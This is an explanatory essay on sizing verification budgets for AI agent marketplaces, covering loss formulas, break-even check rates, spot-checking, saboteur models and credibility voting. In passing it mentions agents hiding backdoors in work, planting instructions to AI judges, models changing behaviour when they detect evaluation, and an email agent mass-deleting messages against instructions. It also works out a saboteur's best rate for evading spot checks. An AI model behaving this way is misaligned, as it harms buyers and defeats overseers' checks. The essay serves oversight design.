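# Setting verification budgets for autonomous agents from violation rates and expected undetected loss

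## What does a designer decide when agents check one another?

A verification budget is the amount that the operator of a system of software agents spends, over a day or a month, on checking the agents' work. The agents are programs, now usually built around a large language model, that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They buy data, write code, or hand parts of a job to other programs. When one agent relies on another, each check of the other's work uses some of the budget, and each skipped check may let bad work through. This trade-off is much older than AI. Tax offices and arms-control inspectors can't inspect everything either, and a branch of game theory studies their problem.

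In a hypothetical marketplace, agents complete 10,000 jobs a day for other agents. One job in a hundred is bad, for example because the code fails or the worker invented the data. A buyer who accepts a bad job loses $200. The operator can check any job for $1, and a check catches nine out of ten bad jobs.

With no checks, the 100 bad jobs cost $20,000 a day. Checking every job costs $10,000 and catches 90 of the bad ones. The ten it misses cost another $2,000, so full checking is cheaper, at $12,000 in total. If only three jobs in a thousand were bad, doing nothing would cost $6,000 a day and checking everything would cost $10,600. The break-even rate, at which a check just pays for itself, lies between these two rates of bad jobs.

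These calculations count no loss when a check catches a bad job, though the buyer still has to find a replacement. They also leave out good jobs wrongly flagged as bad. If checks wrongly flagged one good job in a hundred, they would flag 99 good jobs a day alongside the 90 bad ones.

### Agents that already trade with strangers

Markets of this kind exist on a small scale. The x402 payment protocol lets a program pay for a web resource when it requests it, using a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 11.64 million x402 payments in 30 days up to early August 2026 on Base, one of the blockchains that carry the protocol. In total, 16,892 buyers paid 84,314 sellers $639,049, or about five and a half cents a payment.

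Such counts overstate the market. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million earlier payments on Base, from September 2025 to June 2026, and traced the funding behind the wallets. They classed 21% as fictitious, meaning the money went from a wallet to itself or round a closed loop, and another 64% as transfers within a single cluster of linked wallets. The payments totalled $44.1 million. Only $187,861 of that demonstrably reached a service in the public catalogue, and at most $20.3 million could have passed between independent parties. Strangers probably do trade through agents, but the lower and upper estimates of how much differ by a factor of about 100.

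Banks and card companies are more cautious. In *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, Daly (2026) described a live pilot in which Visa and two payment firms let agents start and complete payments on approved invoices. He judged that agents were still far from choosing vendors and negotiating terms on their own. The pilot's control establishes who an agent is and whether it may pay, but not whether the work it pays for is good.

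The size of the x402 payments also affects the budget. A $1 check costs about 18 times the average payment, so it makes sense only where the damage from a bad purchase far exceeds the price, as when an agent trades on a false quote that it bought for five cents.

### The quantities and the loss formula

A violation is an interaction in which an agent breaks the agreed terms, by intent or by fault. Six quantities describe the marketplace.

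| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Marketplace value |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | interactions | number of jobs in the period | 10,000 a day |
| p | violation rate | share of interactions that are violations | 1% |
| L | loss | damage from one violation that the buyer accepts unnoticed | $200 |
| c | check cost | what one verification costs in money, compute or delay | $1 |
| q | check rate | share of interactions that the designer verifies | the designer's choice |
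| d | catch probability | chance that a check of a real violation reveals it | 90% |

Where p describes the whole population of possible partners, and not one agent or group, it goes by the name of ambient rate.

Of N interactions, N p are violations on average. A check falls on any given violation with probability q and, if it does, reveals it with probability d. The chance of catching that violation is therefore q d and the chance of missing it is 1 − q d. Each miss costs L. Multiplying these together gives the expected undetected loss, the damage from violations that pass unnoticed:

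N p L (1 − q d)

If the operator checks half of the jobs, the expected undetected loss is 10,000 × 0.01 × $200 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9), or $11,000 a day. The verification budget is N q c, here $5,000. In the simplest case, the designer chooses q to minimize the sum of the two, N q c + N p L (1 − q d). Even checking every job leaves a loss of N p L (1 − d), here $2,000, which only a better check can reduce.

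The product q d applies only to spot checks, which are random checks that the checked agent cannot foresee. If the operator instead checks the 5,000 jobs that arrive before noon, the check rate is still one half, but agents that cheat on purpose will learn to cheat in the afternoon, and the loss from them will be the same as with no checks.

### What a check can be

The marketplace has a single price and a single catch probability. Real methods of checking differ in both.

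Buyers of code usually test the output by running the delivered program on cases with known answers. This is cheap but misses anything the cases don't cover. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to agents, lists among its threats a worker that delivers functioning work with a hidden backdoor, which functional tests would not catch.

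Re-running the work costs roughly as much as the job did, and a second run on the same underlying model may repeat the first run's mistake. The buyer can instead ask other agents to judge the result. In one scheme that Tomašev and colleagues describe, several agents do this and those in the majority receive the reward. But an AI judge has to read the work, so a dishonest worker can plant instructions to the judge inside it.

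Logs show how an agent went about a task, which helps when the buyer wants to step in before a long job ends. Logs of a model's written reasoning are less reliable, because that text does not always match the process that produced the answer. A cryptographic proof gives the strongest evidence. With a zk-SNARK, a short mathematical certificate, the worker can prove that a specific program ran correctly on a given input without revealing the data. Producing the proof takes extra compute and time, and it does not establish that the program was right for the job.

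A designer can match the checking method to the stakes. ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and related blockchains, proposes relying on ratings from past clients for small jobs. For large ones, it proposes a cryptographic proof, a re-run by someone who has put down a deposit, or a signed statement from sealed hardware about which code it ran. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked the standard on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found that the registry for these stronger checks was not live on any of them.

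Checks also vary in depth. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models an agent that justifies an action and a receiver that may audit the justification. As in the table above, q is the probability of an audit. The model's budget B is the number of claims one audit covers, not an amount of money per day, and the auditor draws those claims at random from a fixed list. If one claim out of ten contains a violation and the audit tests three, it finds the violation with probability 0.3 at best. Deeper audits therefore raise d. Auditing 60% of jobs at three claims each and auditing 30% at six claims each both catch 18% of violations at best, and they test the same number of claims. If opening an audit also costs money, the rarer, deeper audits are cheaper.

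### Trust as checking saved

Tomašev and colleagues define trust as the delegator's degree of belief that a partner can do the task within its explicit limits and as the delegator intended. They distinguish it from reputation, which is the public, verifiable history of what an agent has done. Trust is private and works as a threshold that each delegator sets for the task and context. An agent with a spotless record on $5 translations may still fall short of the threshold for moving $50,000. They add that higher trust lets the delegator spend less on monitoring and verification.

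Burgess (2026) argues in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* that the purpose of trust is to make that saving. His Promise Theory describes systems through the promises that independent agents make to one another. It treats mistrust as work, because a receiver samples a partner's output more often when the partner looks less reliable. By analogy with kinetic energy, he derives a sampling rate that grows with the square root of the shortfall in trustworthiness, so a shortfall four times as large calls for twice the sampling. A receiver that samples less than this accepts the rest as risk. It seems right that sampling should rise as trustworthiness falls, but the square root rests on the analogy and the quantities under it have no fixed units, so the marketplace operator cannot use the formula to decide whether to check 10% of jobs or 50%.

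The loss formula can express the value of trust in dollars. Checking half of all jobs instead of every job saves the operator $5,000 a day, but at the ambient violation rate of 1% it adds $9,000 of undetected loss. With 10,000 jobs a day from partners whose violation rate is 0.1%, it adds only $900, so the operator comes out ahead. A designer sets up a trust regime by using such differences to write rules on who faces checks, how often, with how much at stake, and when those rules change.

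It is hard to know that a partner's rate is 0.1%, and public reputation is a poor guide at present. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of faking or wrecking a reputation under ERC-8004 between about a quarter of a cent and five and a half cents, depending on the blockchain. They flagged between 59% and 91% of the reviewers as coordinated fake identities. After they removed those reviews, many of the rated agents had no valid feedback left, including 87% of those on Base. If a buyer used such ratings to set its check rate, sellers could avoid checks by paying a few cents for fake reviews.

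### Violation rates that stay put and violation rates that respond

So far we have treated p as a number the designer cannot influence. Whether that is true depends on why violations happen. Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues (2026) describe one case in *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce*. Summer Yue, a director at Meta, had told her email agent to "confirm before acting", but her inbox was so large that the agent lost track of the instruction and began deleting messages en masse. A higher audit rate would not have deterred the agent, because the failure did not depend on the chance of getting caught. The same is true of an attacker who wants to do damage regardless of the consequences. In both cases, a check helps only by catching the violation it examines.

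Other agents, or the people who configure them, weigh the gain from cheating against the risk of being caught. The gain, G, is what the violating agent earns if no check catches it. The penalty, S, is what it loses if caught, including any forfeited deposit. Raising the check rate deters cheating by making it unprofitable for more of these agents, which lowers p.

Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) made this distinction for distributed systems in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*. They wanted services that run across many owners' machines to survive two kinds of misbehaviour. Byzantine nodes are broken, misconfigured or malicious and may do anything. Rational nodes depart from the protocol when it benefits them.

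Most populations will contain both faults and deliberate cheating, so it is better to write the violation rate as p(q) = p_f + p_r(q), where p_f is fixed and p_r(q) depends on the check rate q. Suppose that in the marketplace faults account for 0.6 percentage points of the 1% violation rate and cheating for the other 0.4, and that the cheating stops once the operator checks half of the jobs. The undetected loss at that check rate is then $6,600 a day, compared with the $11,000 that the formula gives with p held at 1%. The $4,400 difference comes from violations that never took place, so it will not appear in a log of caught violations.

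It is unclear which part today's language-model agents belong to. Tomašev and colleagues think most of them arguably have no hidden agenda, but expect this to change in markets where agents act for different owners with unknown aims. They also cite experiments in which frontier models detected that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour. Such an agent's violation rate changes in response to checks it can recognise, even if it has no money to gain, which is another reason to make checks hard to predict.

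Responsive agents react to the checking they expect, so it also matters whether the designer can announce a check rate and be bound to it. Game theorists call this ability commitment.

Treating a violation rate as fixed when it depends on the checks is expensive. Suppose an operator checks every job for a month and finds a violation rate of 0.2%. If that rate is fixed, dropping the checks saves $10,000 a day and raises the undetected loss from $400 to $4,000 a day. If the checks were keeping the rate low and it climbs back to 1% without them, the undetected loss rises to $20,000 a day, and the operator no longer has the checks that would have revealed the increase.

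## When is a single check worth its cost?

Take one job in the marketplace, and suppose that nothing the operator does changes the violation rate. A check costs c and saves p d L on average, so it pays for itself when p d L exceeds c. Dividing by d L gives the break-even rate:

p* = c / (d L)

In the marketplace, the break-even violation rate is $1 / (0.9 × $200), or 0.56%. At a violation rate of 1%, a check costs $1 and saves $1.80 on average. Over 10,000 jobs, that gain of 80 cents adds up to $8,000 a day, the difference between checking nothing ($20,000) and checking everything ($12,000). At 0.3%, a check saves only 54 cents, so checking nothing is cheaper ($6,000 a day against $10,600).

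Factories have used this rule for decades. The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed inspecting every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and inspecting none otherwise. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls the logic unimpeachable but points out that nobody knows the second cost well. Much of it is damage to reputation, and it grows the further a defect travels before someone finds it. Likewise, a wrong figure in an agent's data file costs little if the buyer notices it on opening the file, and far more if three other agents have already built on it. Overestimating this loss can reverse the marketplace's decision to check. If the true loss is $100 instead of $200, the break-even rate doubles to 1.1%, and checking at a 1% violation rate loses money.

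A catch may also be worth less than L, because the buyer still needs the job done. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who hands a task to an AI system, checks the output and redoes the task after finding an error. In its illustrative numbers, failure leaves the worker 14 units worse off than success. A redo reduces the worker's payoff by up to 5 units and works 75% of the time, so catching an error is worth between 5.5 and 10.5 units. If replacing a bad job costs the marketplace buyer an extra $20, the saving falls to $180 and the break-even rate rises to 0.62%.

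### Why the answer is all or nothing, and when it isn't

The daily total from the loss formula, N q c + N p L (1 − q d), can be rearranged:

N p L + N q (c − p d L)

The check rate q appears once in the total, multiplied by a number that does not depend on q. The total is therefore linear in q, so checking either every job or none gives the lowest total. At a 1% violation rate, checking half the jobs costs $16,000 a day, midway between the $20,000 and $12,000 totals at the two extremes.

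This result does not hold when the next check costs more than the last one. Suppose the operator has spare computing capacity for 4,000 checks a day at $1 each, and every check beyond that needs a human reviewer at $3. At a 1% violation rate each check saves $1.80, so the operator should run only the 4,000 cheaper checks.

Deeper checks also cost more. Huang and colleagues assume that a little effort finds the obvious errors, and that each further unit of effort, spent on recomputing results or asking an expert, costs more and finds less. For the marketplace, suppose that spending x dollars on a job catches a share 1 − 10^(−x) of bad jobs. One dollar then catches 90%, as before, and 50 cents catches 68%. At a 1% violation rate, the operator does best by spending 66 cents on every job, the point where one more cent of checking saves one cent of loss. That catches 78% of bad jobs and brings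 the daily total to about $10,980. At 0.3%, where a full $1 check loses money, a 14-cent check on every job brings the total to about $5,750, slightly better than not checking.

When checks come in fixed grades, the operator can compare each grade with the next. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) derives the condition for choosing the stronger check when agents pass work along a chain. In this section's symbols, a stronger check is worth its extra cost when that cost is less than p L times the increase in d. For example, a $3 check that catches 99% of bad jobs catches 9 percentage points more than the $1 check. At a 1% violation rate and a $200 loss, that increase is worth 18 cents per job, which is less than the extra $2. At a $5,000 loss it is worth $4.50, so the stronger check is worth buying.

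Anand and Singh's formula also includes the chance that the agent receiving the work spoils it anyway, which lowers the value of catching an inherited error. If the receiving agent spoils one job in five regardless, the check loses a fifth of its value. But unchecked errors accumulate along a chain. If each agent adds errors to 1% of sound work and nobody checks, 9.6% of the work is bad after ten agents. If each agent checks its input with a 90% catch probability, the rate settles at about 1.1%. The violation rate at one check therefore depends on the checks before it, so comparing grades of check at the unchecked rate gives the wrong answer for a chain. Anand and Singh tested these results only against simulations of their own model, which can reveal errors in the algebra but not how often real agents fail.

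They also consider a cheap check that can break because it runs on the same tool as the work it examines. If the marketplace operator believes its $1 check is broken half the time and catches nothing when broken, the average catch probability falls to 45% and the break-even rate rises to 1.1%. The operator should then switch to a check that does not share the tool, if one is cheap enough, and otherwise stop checking, so more doubt about a check does not always call for a stronger one.

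If the operator can tell that some jobs have a violation rate of 5% and others a rate of 0.1%, it should check the risky ones and leave the rest alone, which gives an overall check rate between zero and one. Deterrence is another reason for an intermediate rate, since agents may stop cheating at a check rate well below one.

Finally, an operator that checks nothing learns nothing about its agents' violation rate. Deming's rule assumes a stable process. Papadakis, a quality engineer who compared the rule with cases from manufacturing, lists two conditions: control charts monitor the process continuously, and no batch comes from a period when the process was out of control. In his cases, practice followed the rule, and full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. Deming hoped better processes would make inspection unnecessary, but in several of these cases the process never became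 good enough and the factory had to keep inspecting everything.

An agent market's operator needs to keep checking jobs to notice changes in the violation rate. Suppose the rate is 0.3% and the operator checks 500 random jobs a day. The checks cost $500 and prevent $270 of losses, so the operator pays a net $230 a day to monitor the rate. If the rate jumps to 1%, perhaps because many workers moved to a new version of the same model, an operator that fails to notice is $8,000 a day worse off than if it checked every job. The random checks would catch about 4.5 violations a day instead of 1.4, which is enough to notice the change within a few days.

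### Honest work that a check refuses

A check can also fail an honest job. Let h be the share of honest jobs that a check wrongly flags, and H the cost of refusing one of them, which includes the delay, the dispute and the price of doing the work again. A check then has an average value of

p d L − (1 − p) h H − c

and the break-even rate becomes

p* = (c + h H) / (d L + h H)

If H is $20 and the check flags one honest job in a hundred, the break-even violation rate rises from 0.56% to 0.67%, so checking is still worthwhile at a violation rate of 1%. If the check flags five honest jobs in a hundred, the break-even rate is 1.1%. At a violation rate of 1%, the operator would then refuse 495 honest jobs a day at a cost of $9,900. Checking every job would cost $21,900 in total, more than the $20,000 lost without checks.

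False alarms matter this much because honest jobs outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1. Raising the catch probability by one percentage point catches one more bad job a day, which saves $200. Lowering the false-alarm rate by one point prevents 99 false alarms a day, which saves $1,980. When the violation rate is low, an operator choosing between two checks should usually compare their false-alarm rates before their catch probabilities.

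An operator can run a second check on flagged jobs instead of refusing them after one failure. In the case where the first check flags 5% of honest jobs, it flags 585 jobs a day, of which 90 are bad. Checking those 585 again costs $585. If the second check makes its mistakes independently of the first, it clears 470 honest jobs, which saves $9,405, and wrongly clears nine bad ones, which costs $1,800. The daily total drops from $21,900 to about $14,900, which makes checking worthwhile again. If both checks use the same model and flag the same honest jobs, the operator pays $585 and gains nothing.

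### Accepting, checking or refusing

A buyer can also refuse a job without checking it, which may be the cheapest choice for suspicious work. If a job is bad with probability p, accepting it costs p L on average. Refusing it costs (1 − p) H on average, because the buyer gives up work that may have been honest. Checking it costs only c if the check is perfect. If L is $200, H is $20 and c is $1, the buyer should accept when p is below 0.5%, refuse when p is above 95%, and check in between.

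An imperfect check narrows this range. If the check misses one bad job in ten, the buyer loses an average of $20 on each bad job it checks. Checking makes sense when the probability that a job is bad is between 0.56% and 47.5%, so a buyer should refuse a job that is more likely bad than good.

To use such thresholds, the buyer needs a probability for each job, and a cheap check can supply one. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study a weak verifier, such as a second model that scores an answer between 0 and 1, alongside an expensive strong verifier that they treat as always right. They prove that if the weak verifier's scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of answers scored 0.7 are correct, the best policy has two thresholds. It accepts answers that score above the upper one, rejects those that score below the lower one, and sends the rest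 to the strong verifier. In marketplace terms, the upper threshold is 1 − c/L and the lower one is c/H, the same as for the buyer with a perfect check.

A verifier's scores need to be sharp, meaning that they often lie close to 0 or 1, as well as calibrated. A verifier that gives every job in the marketplace a score of 0.99 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because the operator can't tell any job from another. Suppose a cheap check sorts the 10,000 jobs into 8,000 with a violation rate of 0.1% and 2,000 with a rate of 4.6%. The operator accepts the large group and runs the $1 check on the small one. The checks cost $2,000, the bad jobs in the unchecked group cost $1,600 and the ones that the checks miss cost $1,840, for a total of $5,440. Checking everything would cost $12,000, so the operator could pay up to about 65 cents a job for the sorting.

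In practice, nobody knows beforehand how well a weak check is calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns the two thresholds as it runs. The user sets a target for the share of wrong answers accepted without a strong check and another for the share of right answers rejected without one. After each strong check, the algorithm adjusts the thresholds to bring these shares towards their targets. It also sends a small random sample of confidently accepted and rejected answers to the strong check, because otherwise a weak check that had started to accept everything would produce no evidence of its mistakes. Because these random checks are rare, the algorithm gives each one more weight, so a check that had a one-in-twenty chance of happening counts twenty times.

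The error shares provably stay within their targets plus a margin, regardless of which questions arrive or how bad the cheap check is. The margin shrinks as more wrong answers come through, so the guarantee is weak where violations are rare. The marketplace has 100 bad jobs a day. If it runs strong checks on a random 5% of the confident decisions and uses a step size of 0.05, the margin at 95% confidence is still about 27 percentage points after a month and 7 after a year.

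In the experiments, the error shares came much closer to the targets than in this worst case. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and DeepSeek-Chat scored them. With both targets at 5%, the error shares ended between 4.3% and 5.3%. The number of strong checks saved depended on how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. On easy problems, correct answers scored 0.90 on average and wrong ones 0.33. On the hardest level, the averages were 0.64 and 0.26, and the scores overlapped much more. At that level, the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, while using the strong verifier on every answer reached 63.5% with 2.8 checks.

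They also had the model solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time, where a single wrong digit usually ruins the puzzle.

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Both checks, 10% error targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Both checks, 1% error targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Strong check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |

The first 1.24 checks add 5.4 percentage points, so they are worth running if a solved puzzle is worth more than 23 checks. Going from 2.87 strong checks to 5.32 adds 1.1 points, so it is worth doing only if a solved puzzle is worth more than about 220 strong checks.

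The strong verifiers in these experiments had access to the correct solutions. On MATH, GPT-4o compared each answer with the answer key, and on Sudoku a program compared each digit with the solved grid. Marketplace buyers of code or research usually have no answer key, and even the strongest check available to them will miss some bad work.

### Stakes so high that a check is worthless

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that a buyer should check more as the stakes rise, but only up to a point. In their example, an agent remembers a customer's address from sixty days ago. It may as well use the address unchecked to post routine printed documents, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable, and decline to ship if it can't.

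Their argument starts from the fact that checking a job does not improve it. A check is worth something only if at least one of its possible results would change the buyer's decision. A buyer that will accept the job whatever the check finds has wasted the dollar, as has one that will refuse it regardless.

Suppose a check gives the right answer nine times out of ten, for honest and bad jobs alike, and costs $1. The job is bad with probability 1%, and declining it costs $20 whether or not it was honest, because the buyer has to start again. If the job passes the check, the chance that it is bad falls from 1% to 0.11%. If it fails, the chance rises to 8.3%. What the buyer should do depends on the loss from accepting a bad job:

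- Below about $350, accept without checking. Up to $240, even a failed check would not justify giving up the job, since 8.3% of $240 is $20. Between $240 and $350 a failed check would change the decision, but not often enough to pay for the check and its false alarms.
- Between about $350 and $16,840, check, and accept only if the job passes.
- Above $16,840, decline without checking. At $17,840 the remaining 0.11% chance already costs $20 on average, so even a job that passes is not worth accepting. The cut-off comes slightly earlier because the check itself costs money.

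A perfect check is an exception because a pass removes all doubt. The check remains worthwhile at any stake, provided it costs less than the chance that the job is honest multiplied by the cost of declining ($19.80 here).

Several imperfect checks can be worth running even when one alone is not. With $50,000 at stake, a job that passes one check still has an expected loss of $56, so the buyer would rather decline it at a cost of $20. If the job passes two independent checks, the chance that it is bad falls to about 0.012% and the expected loss to about $6, so the buyer can accept it. Running the second check only if the job passes the first, and declining after any failure, costs $10.85 on average, which is less than declining outright. A buyer that values each check separately would never run the first, because its result alone can't change the decision.

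Wang and colleagues saw the same problem in AMV-Guard, a program they built to decide whether an agent should act, check or decline. It estimates how likely each remembered fact behind an action is to be wrong, then picks the check with the highest expected value. In ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents send messages and change device settings, it approved 17% of the safe actions when it looked only one check ahead and all of them when it looked two checks ahead.

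On ToolSandbox's test cases, AMV-Guard had a 34% lower verification cost than a version that had the same information but chose its checks in advance, and neither let a harmful action through. A policy that ran every possible check and went ahead unless a fact remained unknown had a higher verification cost and let harmful actions through in 24% of cases, because it ignored how unreliable some of the checks were. A separate test kept the action and the memory the same and changed only the size of the loss. AMV-Guard checked 0% of the low-loss cases, 16% of the medium-loss cases and 63% of the high-loss cases.

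These savings may not carry over to a real market. The team had deliberately changed the simulated world without updating the agent's memory, so acting without checks did harm in 67% of cases. Violations in a marketplace are likely to be far rarer. In a second environment, AppWorld, a simplified version of the program cut checking costs by 21%, but it still let a harmful action through in 7.9% of cases, and the agents completed slightly fewer tasks (28.0% against 30.5%). With only 100 tasks, the differences in harm and completion could be due to chance.

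### Spending a limited budget

If an operator can't afford every check that pays for itself, it makes sense to spend the budget where each dollar avoids the most loss. A check in a given class of jobs avoids an average loss of p d L, or p d L / c per dollar. The operator ranks the classes by this ratio and, starting from the top, checks every job in each class until the money runs out or the ratio falls below 1. If checks raise false alarms, the operator subtracts their cost from p d L before computing the ratio.

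Suppose the 10,000 jobs fall into three classes, and each check costs $1 and catches 90% of bad jobs.

| Loss per bad job | Jobs a day | Violation rate | Bad jobs a day | Loss avoided per $1 of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 | $9.00 |
| $200 | 7,000 | 1% | 70 | $1.80 |
| $20 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | $0.90 |

With $4,000 a day, the operator should check all 1,000 of the $5,000 jobs and 3,000 of the $200 jobs, chosen at random. This avoids $14,400 of loss. Spreading the checks evenly, at 40% of each class, avoids $9,360. Starting with the class that has the highest violation rate avoids only $5,400.

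But starting with that class would catch 108 bad jobs a day, while the best plan catches about 29. An operator that judges plans by the number of violations caught would therefore pick the worst of the three.

The ranking requires the operator to know the violation rate of each class, which is hard when some violations are never detected. It also gives equal weight to two losses of $5,000 and a hundred losses of $100, which is reasonable only while the operator can absorb the larger losses.

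The $20 jobs have more violations than either of the other classes, but checking them loses money at any budget because their violation rate of 5% is slightly below their break-even rate of 5.6%. This assumes that the violation rate stays fixed. Agents that cheat for profit will learn that nobody checks the $20 jobs, and some may start to cut corners on them or split larger jobs into small ones to escape the checks. Only 12 more bad jobs a day would push the class over its break-even rate. If a fifth of the jobs had violations, the loss in that class would rise from $2,000 to $8,000 a day and each $1 check would save $3.60. The operator would then start checking the class. If that drove the violation rate back down to 5%, the checks would again cost more than they saved, and an operator that followed the ranking would drop them.

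## How much loss do random spot checks let through over time?

The loss formula assumes that a check prevents only the loss from the violation it finds. If the marketplace operator checks a random tenth of the jobs, it catches 9 of the 100 bad jobs a day, and the other 91 cost $18,200. But a catch is also evidence about the worker, so the operator can expel that worker and, if buyers have not yet used its earlier jobs, void those as well. One catch then removes many violations that nobody checked.

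Computer scientists studied this effect in volunteer computing, where people lend their computers' idle time to a large calculation. In SETI@home, the best-known project, volunteers' machines searched radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial life. Anyone could join, and Wong's *An Authentication Protocol in Web-computing* reports that the project's managers caught participants claiming credit for unfinished tasks to climb the contributor rankings. Other volunteers returned wrong results because they had patched the software badly, according to Staab's *Reliable Information Acquisition in the Presence of Malicious Sources* (2010). The organisers could not feasibly redo every result.

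### What a saboteur can get away with

*Volunteer Computing* (Sarmenta, 2001) models a master computer that hands out work in batches of n jobs per worker. A fraction f of the workers are saboteurs, and each saboteur spoils a random share s of its jobs. Each job a worker receives has probability q of being a spotter, a job whose correct answer the master already has. When a worker fails a spotter, the master bars that worker, discards all its results and gives the work to others. At q = 10%, the spotters add about 11% to the total work.

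A saboteur gives itself away on a particular job only if the job is a spotter and it spoils that job, which happens with probability q s. It therefore lasts through n jobs with probability (1 − q s)^n. The master accepts results only from workers that last, so the share of accepted results that are wrong is

s f (1 − q s)^n / ((1 − f) + f (1 − q s)^n)

The numerator is the number of wrong results from saboteurs that haven't been caught, and the denominator is the number of workers still in the pool. Suppose one worker in ten is a saboteur, q is 10% and each worker does 50 jobs.

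| Share of jobs the saboteurs spoil | Saboteurs still in after 50 jobs | Accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 0.18% |
| 20% | 36% | 0.78% |
| 50% | 8% | 0.42% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.06% |

Saboteurs that spoil everything do the least damage, because the master catches nearly all of them. To find the worst case, Sarmenta dropped the second term of the denominator, which slightly overstates the error rate, and maximised over s. The worst choice is s = 1 / (q (n + 1)), and the error rate then stays below

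(f / (1 − f)) × 1 / (q n e)

where e is about 2.718. In the example, the saboteur should spoil about one job in five, and the error rate stays below 0.82%. With no checks it could reach 10%. If each check stopped only the job it examined, as in the loss formula, it could still reach 9%.

The e comes from the saboteur's best plan, which is to spoil about 1/q jobs, or ten in this case. This gives it about a 1/e, or 37%, chance of finishing the batch uncaught. On average, it gets at most 1/(q e), or 3.7, wrong results accepted, however long the batch is. Doubling the batch length therefore halves the worst-case error rate for the same share of spotters. The saboteur gains nothing by saving its sabotage for the last few jobs, since being caught at any point voids all its results.

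This worst case assumes the saboteur knows q and n. If the batch grows from 50 jobs per worker to 200 and the saboteur keeps spoiling a fifth of its jobs, the error rate is 0.04%, compared with 0.2% in the worst case.

### Saboteurs that come back

Expulsion works only if it lasts. Sarmenta observed that anyone could open a new email account in minutes and volunteer again. If a saboteur leaves after l jobs, or rejoins at once whenever the master catches it, the error rate can approach

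f / (q l)

In the example, this gives an error rate of 2% for saboteurs that stay for 50 jobs and 5% for those that stay for 20. A longer batch no longer lowers the rate. A saboteur that changes its name after every job has no earlier work to lose, so the error rate is 9%, the same as the loss formula gives.

The operator can respond by making new identities slow or difficult to get, which also changes the incentive to cheat. Sarmenta's simplest remedy was to make newcomers wait for the next batch, but in a long batch this wastes work that honest newcomers could do. He also suggested not telling a saboteur that it has been caught. The master keeps sending it jobs and ignores the answers, so the saboteur doesn't know when to come back under a new identity. He expected this to lower the error rate by a factor of e, from 2% to about 0.7% in the example, but did not prove it.

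In *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, Sarmenta recounts that he first tried spot checks on a real image-rendering job with fewer than 20 machines. To study larger groups, he simulated 200 workers on ten batches of 10,000 jobs and repeated each setting 100 times. Expelled saboteurs returned at the start of the next batch with a clean record. The error rates followed the formula closely. Even when 70% of the workers were saboteurs, spot checks at q = 10% kept the error rate to about 4.5% at worst.

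The agreement is good evidence that the algebra is right but weak evidence about real saboteurs, because all the simulated workers ran at the same speed, the honest ones never made mistakes, and the saboteurs cheated at a fixed rate.

### Voting and credibility

Spot checks lower the error rate only in proportion to the number of jobs per worker, so very low error rates need another method, traditionally voting. The master gives the same job to several workers and accepts the first answer that m of them return. If wrong answers always match, voting with m = 2 and f = 1% leaves about 0.03% of accepted results wrong. At f = 20%, more than 1% are still wrong even when the master waits for six matching answers. Voting also at least doubles the work, even when nobody cheats.

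Sarmenta instead estimated the probability that each result is correct, which he called its credibility, and accepted the result once this passed a threshold. A worker gains credibility by passing spot checks. If saboteurs can return under new names, the estimated chance that a worker's result is wrong is f/k after it has passed k checks. With f = 20%, the estimate is 20% for a newcomer and 2.9% after seven passed checks. If two workers who have each passed seven checks independently return the same answer, the chance that it is wrong falls to about 0.09%. A single worker would have to pass more than 200 checks to reach the same level. The master repeats a job only while its credibility is too low, so jobs done by workers who have passed many checks often don't need repeating.

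Suppose a fifth of the workers are saboteurs and the user will tolerate one wrong result in a million. The slowdown is the running time divided by the running time without protection.

| Method | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Accept the first answer with m votes | above 32 |
| Accept an answer once it is m votes ahead | about 16 |
| Credibility, expelled saboteurs return in the next batch | about 3 |
| Credibility, expelled saboteurs return at once | about 3.5 |
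| The same, with votes also serving as spot checks | about 2.5 |

The two voting figures come from formulas, because Sarmenta simulated simple voting only up to m = 4. It is fairer to compare credibility with the stricter of the two voting rules, and credibility still does better by a factor of about five. The simulated error rates stayed below the chosen thresholds at every sabotage rate he tried.

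More spot checks build credibility faster and so reduce the voting needed, but they also take time. Watanabe, Fukushi and Horiguchi (2008), in *Optimal spot-checking to minimize the computation time in volunteer computing*, showed that one spot-check rate best balances these effects. Fifteen years after Sarmenta's thesis, Sakai and Fukushi (2016), in *A Reliable Volunteer Computing System with Credibility-based Voting*, built a working system and remarked that nobody had yet fully studied the practical performance of credibility-based voting.

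Agent marketplaces can use voting for only some jobs, because the master has to be able to tell whether two answers are the same. This can fail even in scientific computing. Wong cites a protein-folding project in which the same program gave noticeably different results on Linux and Windows. Two agents that each write a correct program will almost never write the same one, so a buyer would have to compare what the programs do, which is itself a check.

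### When buyers have already used the work

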